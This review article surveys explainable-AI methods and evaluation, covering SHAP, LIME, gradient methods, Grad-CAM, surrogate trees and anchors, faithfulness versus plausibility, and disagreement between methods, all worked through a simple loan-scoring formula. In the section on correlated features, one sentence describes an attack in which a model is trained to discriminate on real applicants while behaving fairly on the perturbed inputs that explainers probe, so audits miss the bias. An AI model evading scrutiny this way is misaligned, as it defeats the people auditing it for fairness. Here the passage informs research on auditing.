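# Explanation formats and evaluation metrics in explainable AI, and how they vary by application domain

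## What counts as an explanation, and what it means to evaluate one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people how a model arrives at its outputs. A modern neural network contains millions of learned numbers, and its developers can look at every one of them and still not know why it flagged a particular scan as cancerous. Researchers have developed many methods to address this, with outputs ranging from a coloured overlay on an image to a sentence of plain English. But Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found no consensus on what an explanation is, and little more on how to tell a good one from a bad one.

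*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives a usable working definition of an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. Reasoning is how one input led to one output, functioning is the model's internal workings, and behaviour is the overall relation between inputs and outputs, which an observer can study without examining those workings. The definition is deliberately broad, so two explanations of the same model can both satisfy it while answering quite different questions.

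### Model, method and explanation

A model here is a function that a computer has learned from examples. It takes a list of features, which are measured properties of a case, and returns a prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network in critical care. Its features include age and pre-existing conditions, and its target, the real-world fact it is meant to predict, is whether the patient dies.

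Now suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this model:

Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in job

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in the job, with money in thousands, and approves anyone with 40 points or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 20 and 2 years in the job scores 60 − 60 + 10 = 10 and doesn't get the loan. The average applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and 4 years in the job, scores 80 − 45 + 20 = 55 and gets the loan. No bank would need XAI for a formula this short, but anyone can check a proposed explanation of it against the arithmetic, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

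It helps to distinguish the thing being explained, here the refusal, from the process of explaining it and from the output of that process. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) uses terms from philosophy for these three, calling them the *explanandum*, the *explanation* and the *explanans*. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the terms with an image classifier. The classifier's decision about a picture is the explanandum. Grad-CAM, an algorithm that estimates which regions of the picture mattered, is the explanation, and the heatmap it produces is the explanans. It is more common, and clearer for most purposes, to call the procedure an explanation method and its output the explanation.

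The reader must then assign meaning to the explanation, a step Palacio and colleagues call interpretation. This step can fail even if the earlier ones were sound. A heatmap is useless to someone who does not know whether red stands for high or low values. *GFGE* (2026) describes the analyst who gives an explanation and the person who receives it as using different frameworks to read it, so the recipient may not understand it as the analyst intended. With the loan model, an applicant who learns that debt took 60 points off their score may conclude that their debt is extraordinary, even though debt takes 45 points off the average applicant's score.

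### Local or global, post-hoc or built-in

A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. In the loan model, a global explanation is that every thousand of debt costs an applicant 3 points. A local explanation is that this applicant's debt cancelled out the points from their income. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that global explanations suit scientific understanding and the search for bias, while someone who wants a specific decision justified, such as a loan rejection, needs a local one. With a linear formula, either explanation is easy to derive from the other. In a neural network, the effect of debt may vary between applicants, so an explanation of one refusal may be a poor guide to the next.

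The other common distinction is where the explanation comes from. In the post-hoc approach, a separate method explains a model after training. The alternative is to design a model that people can read directly, like the loan formula, which is its own explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)*, a survey of such readable models, says that reviews have "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. This matters because a designer who can build a readable model of equal accuracy may not need a post-hoc method. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that readable models are preferable where they are feasible, but add that some models, including large language models, have no known version that is readable by design, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only tools available.

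The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that readable, or "inherently interpretable", models give more faithful explanations than post-hoc methods. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that puts a weight on each word. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output.

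Haufe and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which affects even a two-term formula. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. The best model corrects each blood-pressure reading for the patient's age, so it must give age a weight. Age is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, a feature that improves the prediction but has no association of its own with the target. In the simplest case, a feature X₁ equals the target Y minus unrelated noise X₂. The best model adds X₁ and X₂ and recovers Y exactly. Both features have a weight of 1, although X₂ alone carries no information about Y.

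A person can read a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. For example, the loan formula shows that the bank rewards years in the job, but not that people who stay longer in a job are more likely to repay.

### Who reads explanations

*Beyond Technocratic XAI (2025)* sorts the readers of explanations into developers, validators, operators and subjects. Developers build and debug the model and want technical detail. Validators check a system against regulatory standards and need a structured explanation they can compare with those standards. Operators use the outputs in their work. Subjects are the people the decision is about, and they need an explanation accessible enough to help them contest or change the result.

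In practice, developers have been the main audience for explanations. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed around fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that machine-learning engineers were the most common users of explanations, mostly to debug their own models. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators came next, and explanations seldom reached the people affected by the models. This emphasis on developers seems to have lasted, as Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still describes current methods as leaning too far towards the developer's perspective.

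This matters for evaluation because readers want different things from an explanation. Haufe and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician who asks whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so they can drop the rest. They conclude that no single explanation can answer all of these questions. At the bank, the developer wants to know whether the formula treats debt sensibly across thousands of cases, the loan officer wants to know whether to overrule this refusal, and the applicant wants to know what would have to change for approval. An explanation that is excellent for the developer may be worthless to the applicant, and a quality score that doesn't account for the reader won't reflect that difference.

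### Faithfulness and plausibility

The literature often uses two standards of quality that people often confuse. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg did much to clarify the distinction.

Suppose the bank's software gives too little time in the job as the main reason for refusing the applicant. A loan officer would probably find that convincing. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the shorter time in the job accounts for only 10 of the 45 points between this applicant and the average one, less than either income or debt. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems that are prone to this by design, in which a text generator learns from justifications written by people and then supplies one for each of the model's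 outputs. This training favours text that people find convincing, but doesn't guarantee that the text reflects the model's computation. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, since the judge will mistake the explanation for the actual basis for the prediction.

Seeing whether an explanation makes sense is not enough to evaluate it. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with a figure in which a classifier labels a picture as a bird and two different heatmaps accompany the label. If a sound model uses the bird and a flawed one uses the background, pairing each model with each heatmap gives four possible combinations.

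| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | Heatmap on the bird. The viewer trusts a good model. | Heatmap on the background. The viewer may reject a good model. |
| **Flawed model** | Heatmap on the background. The viewer cannot tell whether the model or the method is at fault. | Heatmap on the bird. The viewer trusts a bad model. |

The viewer sees the heatmap but not the table. A sound model with a faithful explanation would produce a heatmap on the bird, but a flawed model with an unfaithful explanation could produce one too. A heatmap on the background is just as ambiguous. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, a viewer who judges by appearances reaches a correct conclusion in only one of the four cases, when the model is sound and the explanation is faithful. This is a little strict, since a viewer who blames the model for an odd heatmap will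 sometimes be right, though only by guessing.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, to destroy what the classifiers had learned. An explanation that depends on the model should then change drastically. Heatmaps from a method called Guided Backpropagation did not change at all, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. With some other methods, the shape of a bird in a photograph remained visible in the heatmap after several blocks of the network had become random, so the heatmap looked sensible only because the photograph contained a bird.

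*Right for the Wrong Reasons? (2026)* reports experiments with training techniques meant to make image models rely on the proper evidence. Some of the techniques raised plausibility more consistently than they raised measured faithfulness, and one made models more robust against misleading shortcuts while lowering the faithfulness score. Conversely, a high faithfulness score does not show that a model uses the right evidence, because an explanation can faithfully describe a model that relies on the wrong evidence.

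Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model and therefore loses information, so the two will always differ on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

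### Three levels of evaluation

If looking at an explanation is not enough to evaluate it, researchers need tests. Most of the field still sorts these tests into levels, using a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. The levels differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts the explanation in front of its intended users on their real task. Doctors make diagnoses with it, or loan officers use it to catch wrong refusals, and the researcher measures whether they do better. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline: how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.
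- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might also see an applicant's details with an explanation and predict whether the model approves the loan, which researchers call forward simulation, or work out what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.
- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. A program computes a proxy for quality, for instance the number of features an explanation mentions, or how far the score moves after the program alters the feature that the explanation ranks highest.

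Stefanowski notes that computed metrics dominate the literature, which is unsurprising because they cost almost nothing, while experiments with experts are expensive and slow. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed metrics most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model or the property in question. For example, if user studies have shown that people understand short rule lists better than long ones, a researcher can reasonably use the number of rules to measure how understandable a list is. Without such studies, the count measures only the list's length. Doshi-Velez and Kim make exceptions for methods too immature to try on people and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical.

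Researchers have only recently begun to run controlled tests of the condition for faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI that sorted time series (measurements plotted over time) into two classes. A highlighted region showed what each decision supposedly rested on. Because the researchers had built the AI themselves, they could set how much the highlight overlapped with the true region: 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants did worse at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. When a metric ranks one method a few points above another, it may therefore be measuring a real difference in the explanations that does not affect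 the people who read them.

The evidence is less encouraging for counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would have led to a different output. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception? (2026)* found that the usual computed metrics agreed only weakly with people's ratings of quality, and that combining more metrics often made predictions of those ratings worse. Ratings partly measure plausibility, so a metric of pure faithfulness could disagree with them and still be valid. Weak agreement is a problem, though, for metrics that are meant to stand in for the user's view.

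Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating every computed metric as a hypothesis, so that before relying on stability or brevity, researchers would have to show that it predicts how well people perform a specific task. This would restore a stricter version of the 2017 condition, applied to each task separately. User studies would still not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight misrepresented what the model had done. That system might be good enough for a loan officer who only needs to know when to overrule the score, but it would be useless to an applicant who wants to know why the loan was refused.

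## Feature scores and saliency maps

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. For a loan decision, the reader usually sees a short bar chart, with one bar for income, one for debt and so on. For an image, every pixel or region gets a score, and software displays the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call feature attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them. Different attribution methods compute different quantities, even though their charts look much the same.

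### Shapley values

The best-known scores for tabular data come from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a method from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

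Take the refused loan applicant, who scored 10 when the average applicant scores 55. To find the contribution of income, start with the average applicant and switch features to the refused applicant's values one at a time. If income goes first, the score falls from 55 to 35. If debt goes first, the score falls to 40, and income then takes it down to 20. SHAP does this for every subset S of the other features and takes a weighted average of the changes:

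φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have this applicant's values. The exclamation mark is a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The weight is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. A Shapley value is therefore the average effect of switching a feature, over every order in which one could switch them all. For income there are four subsets:

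| Already switched | Score before | Score after switching income | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 35 | −20 | 1/3 |
| Debt | 40 | 20 | −20 | 1/6 |
| Years in job | 45 | 25 | −20 | 1/6 |
| Debt and years in job | 30 | 10 | −20 | 1/3 |

The change is −20 every time, so income gets −20. The same procedure gives −15 for debt and −10 for years in the job, and the three values sum to −45, which equals 10 − 55. For a linear formula, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut: multiply each feature's weight by its value minus its average. For income, this gives 2 × (30 − 40) = −20.

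The averaging matters only when features interact. Suppose the bank subtracts another 6 points from anyone with both below-average income and above-average debt, so the applicant now scores 4. Switching income lowers the score by 20 points if debt is still average, but by 26 if debt has already been switched. SHAP weights the two cases equally, so income gets −23. Debt gets −18 by the same reasoning, which means the extra penalty is split evenly between the two features.

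Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Sarpong and Commey point out that this result leaves open the choice of v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. Most models cannot run when a feature such as income is missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place.

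Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty features. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute them exactly and much faster.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME builds a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the complex one that only has to hold near a single input. The procedure has four steps:

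1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the "super-pixels" of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing, and run the model on all of them. In an image, a missing patch turns grey.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies close to the original count for more.
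4. Fit a linear model that predicts the complex model's outputs from which parts are present, using the weights and a cap on the number of parts.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on messages not used in training. For one message, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Feature attribution is most useful in cases like this, where anyone who reads the list can see that something is wrong with the data.

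If the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no linear model will describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The result also depends on σ, because someone must choose what counts as near. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients equal Shapley values when step 3 uses a particular weighting and no penalty on complexity, which is how KernelSHAP works. With LIME's original weighting, which Lundberg and Lee describe as heuristic, the scores need not add up to the prediction.

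### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

A photograph 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers, far too many to switch in every combination. Gradient methods instead measure how fast the model's score for a class, say "bird", would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A neural network can compute this rate, the gradient, for every pixel in a single backward pass. The simplest saliency map plots the size of each gradient and drops its sign, so it does not distinguish pixels that raise the score when brightened from pixels that lower it.

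Plain gradients fail where a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and must be responsible for the whole rise. Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one:

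IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model's score, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The baseline represents the absence of the features, and for photographs Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. In practice, the software makes between 20 and 300 intermediate images, which brighten gradually from black to the full photograph. It then averages the gradients and multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′). For the original loan formula, with the average applicant as baseline, integrated gradients gives the same −20, −15 and −10 as SHAP.

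Grad-CAM scores regions. In a convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, the last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these gradients to get one weight for the map. It then combines the maps:

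Heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, αₖ is its weight, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the maps have values of 4 and 3 gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. A cell where they have values of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the saliency map does not show evidence against the class.

The software then stretches the grid over the photograph. If the grid is 7 cells by 7 and the photograph is 224 pixels square, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The stretching gives the coloured blob its smooth outline. Sarpong and Commey also note that averaging the gradients can produce a map that does not reflect the prediction. The HiResCAM variant omits the averaging for this reason.

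### What readers take the scores to mean

The −15 for debt means only that, with interactions shared out by Shapley's rule, this applicant's debt accounts for 15 of the points separating them from an average applicant. It does not show the best way to gain the 30 points needed for approval. Income has the largest score, −20, but it would have to rise by half, from 30 to 45, to gain those points, whereas halving the debt would be enough. Paying off the debt entirely would gain 60 points, not 15. With the extra penalty in force, the score does not even match the effect of bringing debt down to the average. Debt gets −18, but that change would raise the total by 21 because it would remove the whole penalty.

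Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. Standard attribution methods support none of these without strong assumptions about how the data arose. A model may use age only to correct another measurement, as in Haufe and colleagues' blood-pressure example, but age will still get a score.

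In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman says that people who rely on SHAP frequently misunderstand it. She also argues that because feature scores are a function of the input and the prediction, they add no information about whether a loan applicant will repay beyond what those two already contain. An ideally rational loan officer who knew how the data arose would gain nothing from them. Real loan officers might, if the scores let them compare the model's use of the features with their own knowledge of lending. Hullman still thinks researchers should have to specify the decision an explanation is meant to improve and show how it could help.

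### Correlated features

The choice of v is hardest when features are correlated. Suppose another bank scores applicants as 2 × income and ignores rent, although rent follows income exactly in its data. The average applicant scores 80 and this one scores 60. One way to handle a missing feature is to fill it in from other applicants, regardless of the known features. Income then gets −20 and rent gets 0, which accurately describes the formula. The other way is to fill it in with what the known features imply. The applicant's rent then reveals their income, so whichever feature comes first gets the full −20. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets −10, even though the formula never uses rent.

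Sarpong and Commey cite defenders of both choices. Janzing and colleagues prefer the first because the second confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that the first tests the model on people who could not exist, such as a low earner with a high earner's rent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but suggest assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation, which amounts to using the first. KernelSHAP makes that assumption by default, so a chart labelled "SHAP" may not show the quantity in the original definition.

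The unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate also make it possible to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained a model to discriminate on real applicants but not on those inputs, so the explanations showed no sign of bias.

### Baselines

The baseline can change an explanation just as much. One possible baseline is someone the bank only just approved, who has the same income and time in the job as the refused applicant but a debt of 10 and a score of 40. With this baseline, every method that divides up the gap between the two scores gives debt −30 and the other two features 0. With the average applicant as the baseline, income was the main reason for the refusal. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who sees only one cannot tell that the other exists.

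Integrated gradients scales each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a pure black pixel scores zero however much the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead. They also cite Sturmfels and colleagues' finding that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' scores. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests ways of altering satellite radar images in flood detection, also treats a single method's settings as a source of conflicting explanations.

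### Where the model looked

Even an accurate heatmap doesn't show which features of the highlighted region the model used. A red patch over a dog's head would look the same whether the network responded to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour, and readers tend to assume it used whatever they would have looked for themselves. Some evidence also has no specific location. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of super-pixels can explain because the tone covers the whole image.

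### The disagreement problem

Since these methods make different choices, they often give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. All but one thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods. They expected methods to agree on the top features, their order, their signs, and the relative order of features the data scientists cared about, such as salary and credit score.

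Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires each shared feature to be in the same position. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news texts and photographs.

- **Tables.** One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but this was partly automatic, since any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three.
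- **Text.** Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news by topic. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- **Images.** LIME and KernelSHAP, both scoring super-pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

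The extent of disagreement depends heavily on the data, the size of the units and the measure. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with less strict measures, such as one that gives partial credit when a feature is a place or two out of position.

A second study examined what people do when explanations conflict. The researchers showed 25 participants, about half of them from the interviews, pairs of COMPAS explanations selected because they disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, in 7 per cent. Their reasons often had little to do with the specific case. Some thought one method had better theory behind it or was more recent, and some said that LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data. Others chose by plausibility, picking the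 explanation that matched their intuition.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed using a metric such as fidelity. The sample is small, but it suggests that people often choose a method, and therefore an explanation, out of habit.

### Different questions, different answers

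One reply is that most of these conflicts are not errors. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement says something about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same baseline, the same treatment of missing features and the same path or way of altering the input. Otherwise it reflects those choices. The loan formula bears this out:

| Method | Income | Debt | Years in job | What the scores describe |
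|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 5 | Effect of one more unit |
| Gradient × input | 60 | −60 | 10 | Shares of the score of 10, counted from zero |
| SHAP | −20 | −15 | −10 | Shares of the gap to the average applicant |

Every row is correct, but each ranks the features differently, and income is positive in two rows and negative in the third. The table also explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in the tabular data. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed much less. For a linear formula, SmoothGrad equals the gradient, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input.

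I would accept most of this reply, with two reservations.

Two methods can share a model, an input and a baseline and still give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which determines the result, while Shapley's method splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Sarpong and Commey would correctly count this as a difference of path, but that gives a loan officer no reason to choose one path over the other.

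The other reservation is that, in practice, bar charts are usually presented without the question they answer, and participants in Krishna's study had to choose between such charts. Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers report the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the other settings with every attribution. They would also check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, and that neither result is due to too few samples, before calling a conflict between the methods substantive.

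Other researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement or find where it matters less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) added agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where explanations already agree, and shows that correlation between features can cause disagreement even when a feature's effect is linear. However, agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because methods that agree can all be wrong, a point made in the flood-detection paper.

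Even with a single explanation method, explanations can vary with the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the explanations of different models that made the same predictions. Across 20 datasets, 76.8 per cent of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8 per cent had none in common. In census data, for example, sex might be among the top three features for a person under logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but not under XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. An audit for sex discrimination would then flag only the first model, although both had made the same decision about that person.

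## Rules, counterfactuals, examples and concepts

A chart of feature scores describes a bank's refusal of one loan applicant. Unlike the chart, rules show which other applicants the bank would refuse, and counterfactuals show what this applicant would have to change to get the loan. Examples compare the applicant with other people, and concepts describe a model in terms, such as "stripes", that are not among its inputs.

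### Surrogate trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is debt above 20?", with a decision at the end of each branch. Each path from the top to a decision is a rule. To explain a complex model with a tree, a developer runs the model on many inputs, records its outputs and trains a small tree to reproduce them. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the benefit is being able to reason with the tree directly instead of querying the model. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN extracted trees from neural networks as early as 1995.

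The usual quality measure for a surrogate tree is fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the model give the same output. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) trained surrogate trees at most three questions deep on five datasets about credit and income. Fidelity ranged from 77 per cent on German credit data to 98 per cent on another credit dataset. On census income data, allowing five questions instead of three raised fidelity from 92 to 95 per cent, but the average rule grew from about three conditions to four.

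A fidelity figure needs a baseline. If a bank's model refuses 5 per cent of applicants, a decision tree with no splits that approves everyone will match the model for 95 per cent of applicants but explain none of the refusals.

Fitting the tree only to cases near one applicant often raises fidelity, because the model usually behaves more simply there. On the German credit data, State and colleagues raised fidelity from 77 to 95 per cent this way. But for about a third of the applicants, the local tree contained no rule that led to the opposite decision. State and colleagues attribute such failures to the artificial cases used to train the tree. If the model gives all of those cases the same decision, a tree that always predicts that decision is perfectly faithful to the model on them, but it cannot show the applicant how to get a different one.

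Trees also represent gradual trade-offs poorly. In the loan formula, a little more income makes up for a little more debt, so the boundary between approval and refusal slopes. An ordinary tree splits on one feature at a time, so it can only approximate the slope with steps. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found a related problem with neural networks, where the fidelity of ordinary local trees levelled off or dropped once the network had more than two or three layers.

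Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, can be converted into a single tree with identical outputs. This removes the fidelity problem, but even the smallest such tree may be far too large to read.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule for a single prediction. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines it as a set of conditions sufficient to keep the prediction the same, whatever the values of the other features. For a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, one anchor was the presence of the words "not" and "bad". When a sentence contained both words, the model almost always predicted a positive review.

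An anchor has two quality measures, both calculated from altered versions of the original input:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A )

coverage(A) = P( z meets A )

Here x is the original input, f is the model, A is the rule and z is a randomly altered input. Precision is how often the model gives the same output for z as for x when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies.

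For the refused loan applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 20 and 2 years in the job, one possible rule is "income at most 30, debt at least 20, fewer than 8 years in the job: refused". An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 20 and exactly 8 years in the job would score 60 − 60 + 5 × 8 = 40. Everyone the rule covers scores below 40 and is refused, so its precision is 100 per cent.

Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 applicants meet the first two conditions, and 20 of them have been in their job for 8 years or more. The full rule then covers the remaining 180. Dropping the clause about years widens coverage from 18 to 20 per cent. Precision is still at least 90 per cent, because the model refuses at least 180 of the 200. It may be higher, because some of the 20 long-serving applicants have lower incomes or larger debts and don't get the loan either. Ribeiro and colleagues set the required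 precision at 95 per cent, so the shorter rule would qualify only if the model refused at least 10 of those 20.

The software can't check every possible rule, so it builds them up:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make a set of longer candidates by adding one condition to each rule kept so far.
3. Run the model on altered inputs that meet each candidate, with most of the runs going to candidates whose ranking is still in doubt.
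4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and return to step 2.
5. Among the rules that very probably meet the required precision, choose the one with the greatest coverage.

A rule's precision depends on how the software alters the input. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches named in the rule and pasted another picture over the rest. An image classifier still predicted "beagle" with over 90 per cent confidence when the dog appeared to be underwater or to have a human body. This shows what the classifier can do without, but precision calculated from such pictures is weak evidence of how well the rule holds for realistic photographs.

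Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, which they had also invented, in a study of 26 students who knew some machine learning. The students predicted a model's outputs for new cases and could answer "I don't know". On census income data, after seeing one explanation, students with an anchor got all their predictions right, against 68 per cent with LIME, and took less than half as long. However, they made predictions for only 43 per cent of cases, against 89 per cent with LIME. After a second explanation, students with anchors were no longer more accurate on this dataset (87 per cent against 90), but they became more accurate on data about released prisoners (96 against 73). The study is small, but students with anchors could see when a rule did not apply and hold back from predicting, which is a real benefit.

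Anchors are less useful when a prediction was close to going the other way. In the census experiment, the model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and almost any change to his details would have reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, sex, occupation and country, so it was precise but applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME might work better here.

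A short anchor can also mislead because it gives conditions that are sufficient for refusal but doesn't show what happens when they aren't met. An applicant who reads "income at most 30" may think that earning 31 would help. The rule would no longer apply to them, but their score would be 12 and the bank would still refuse them.

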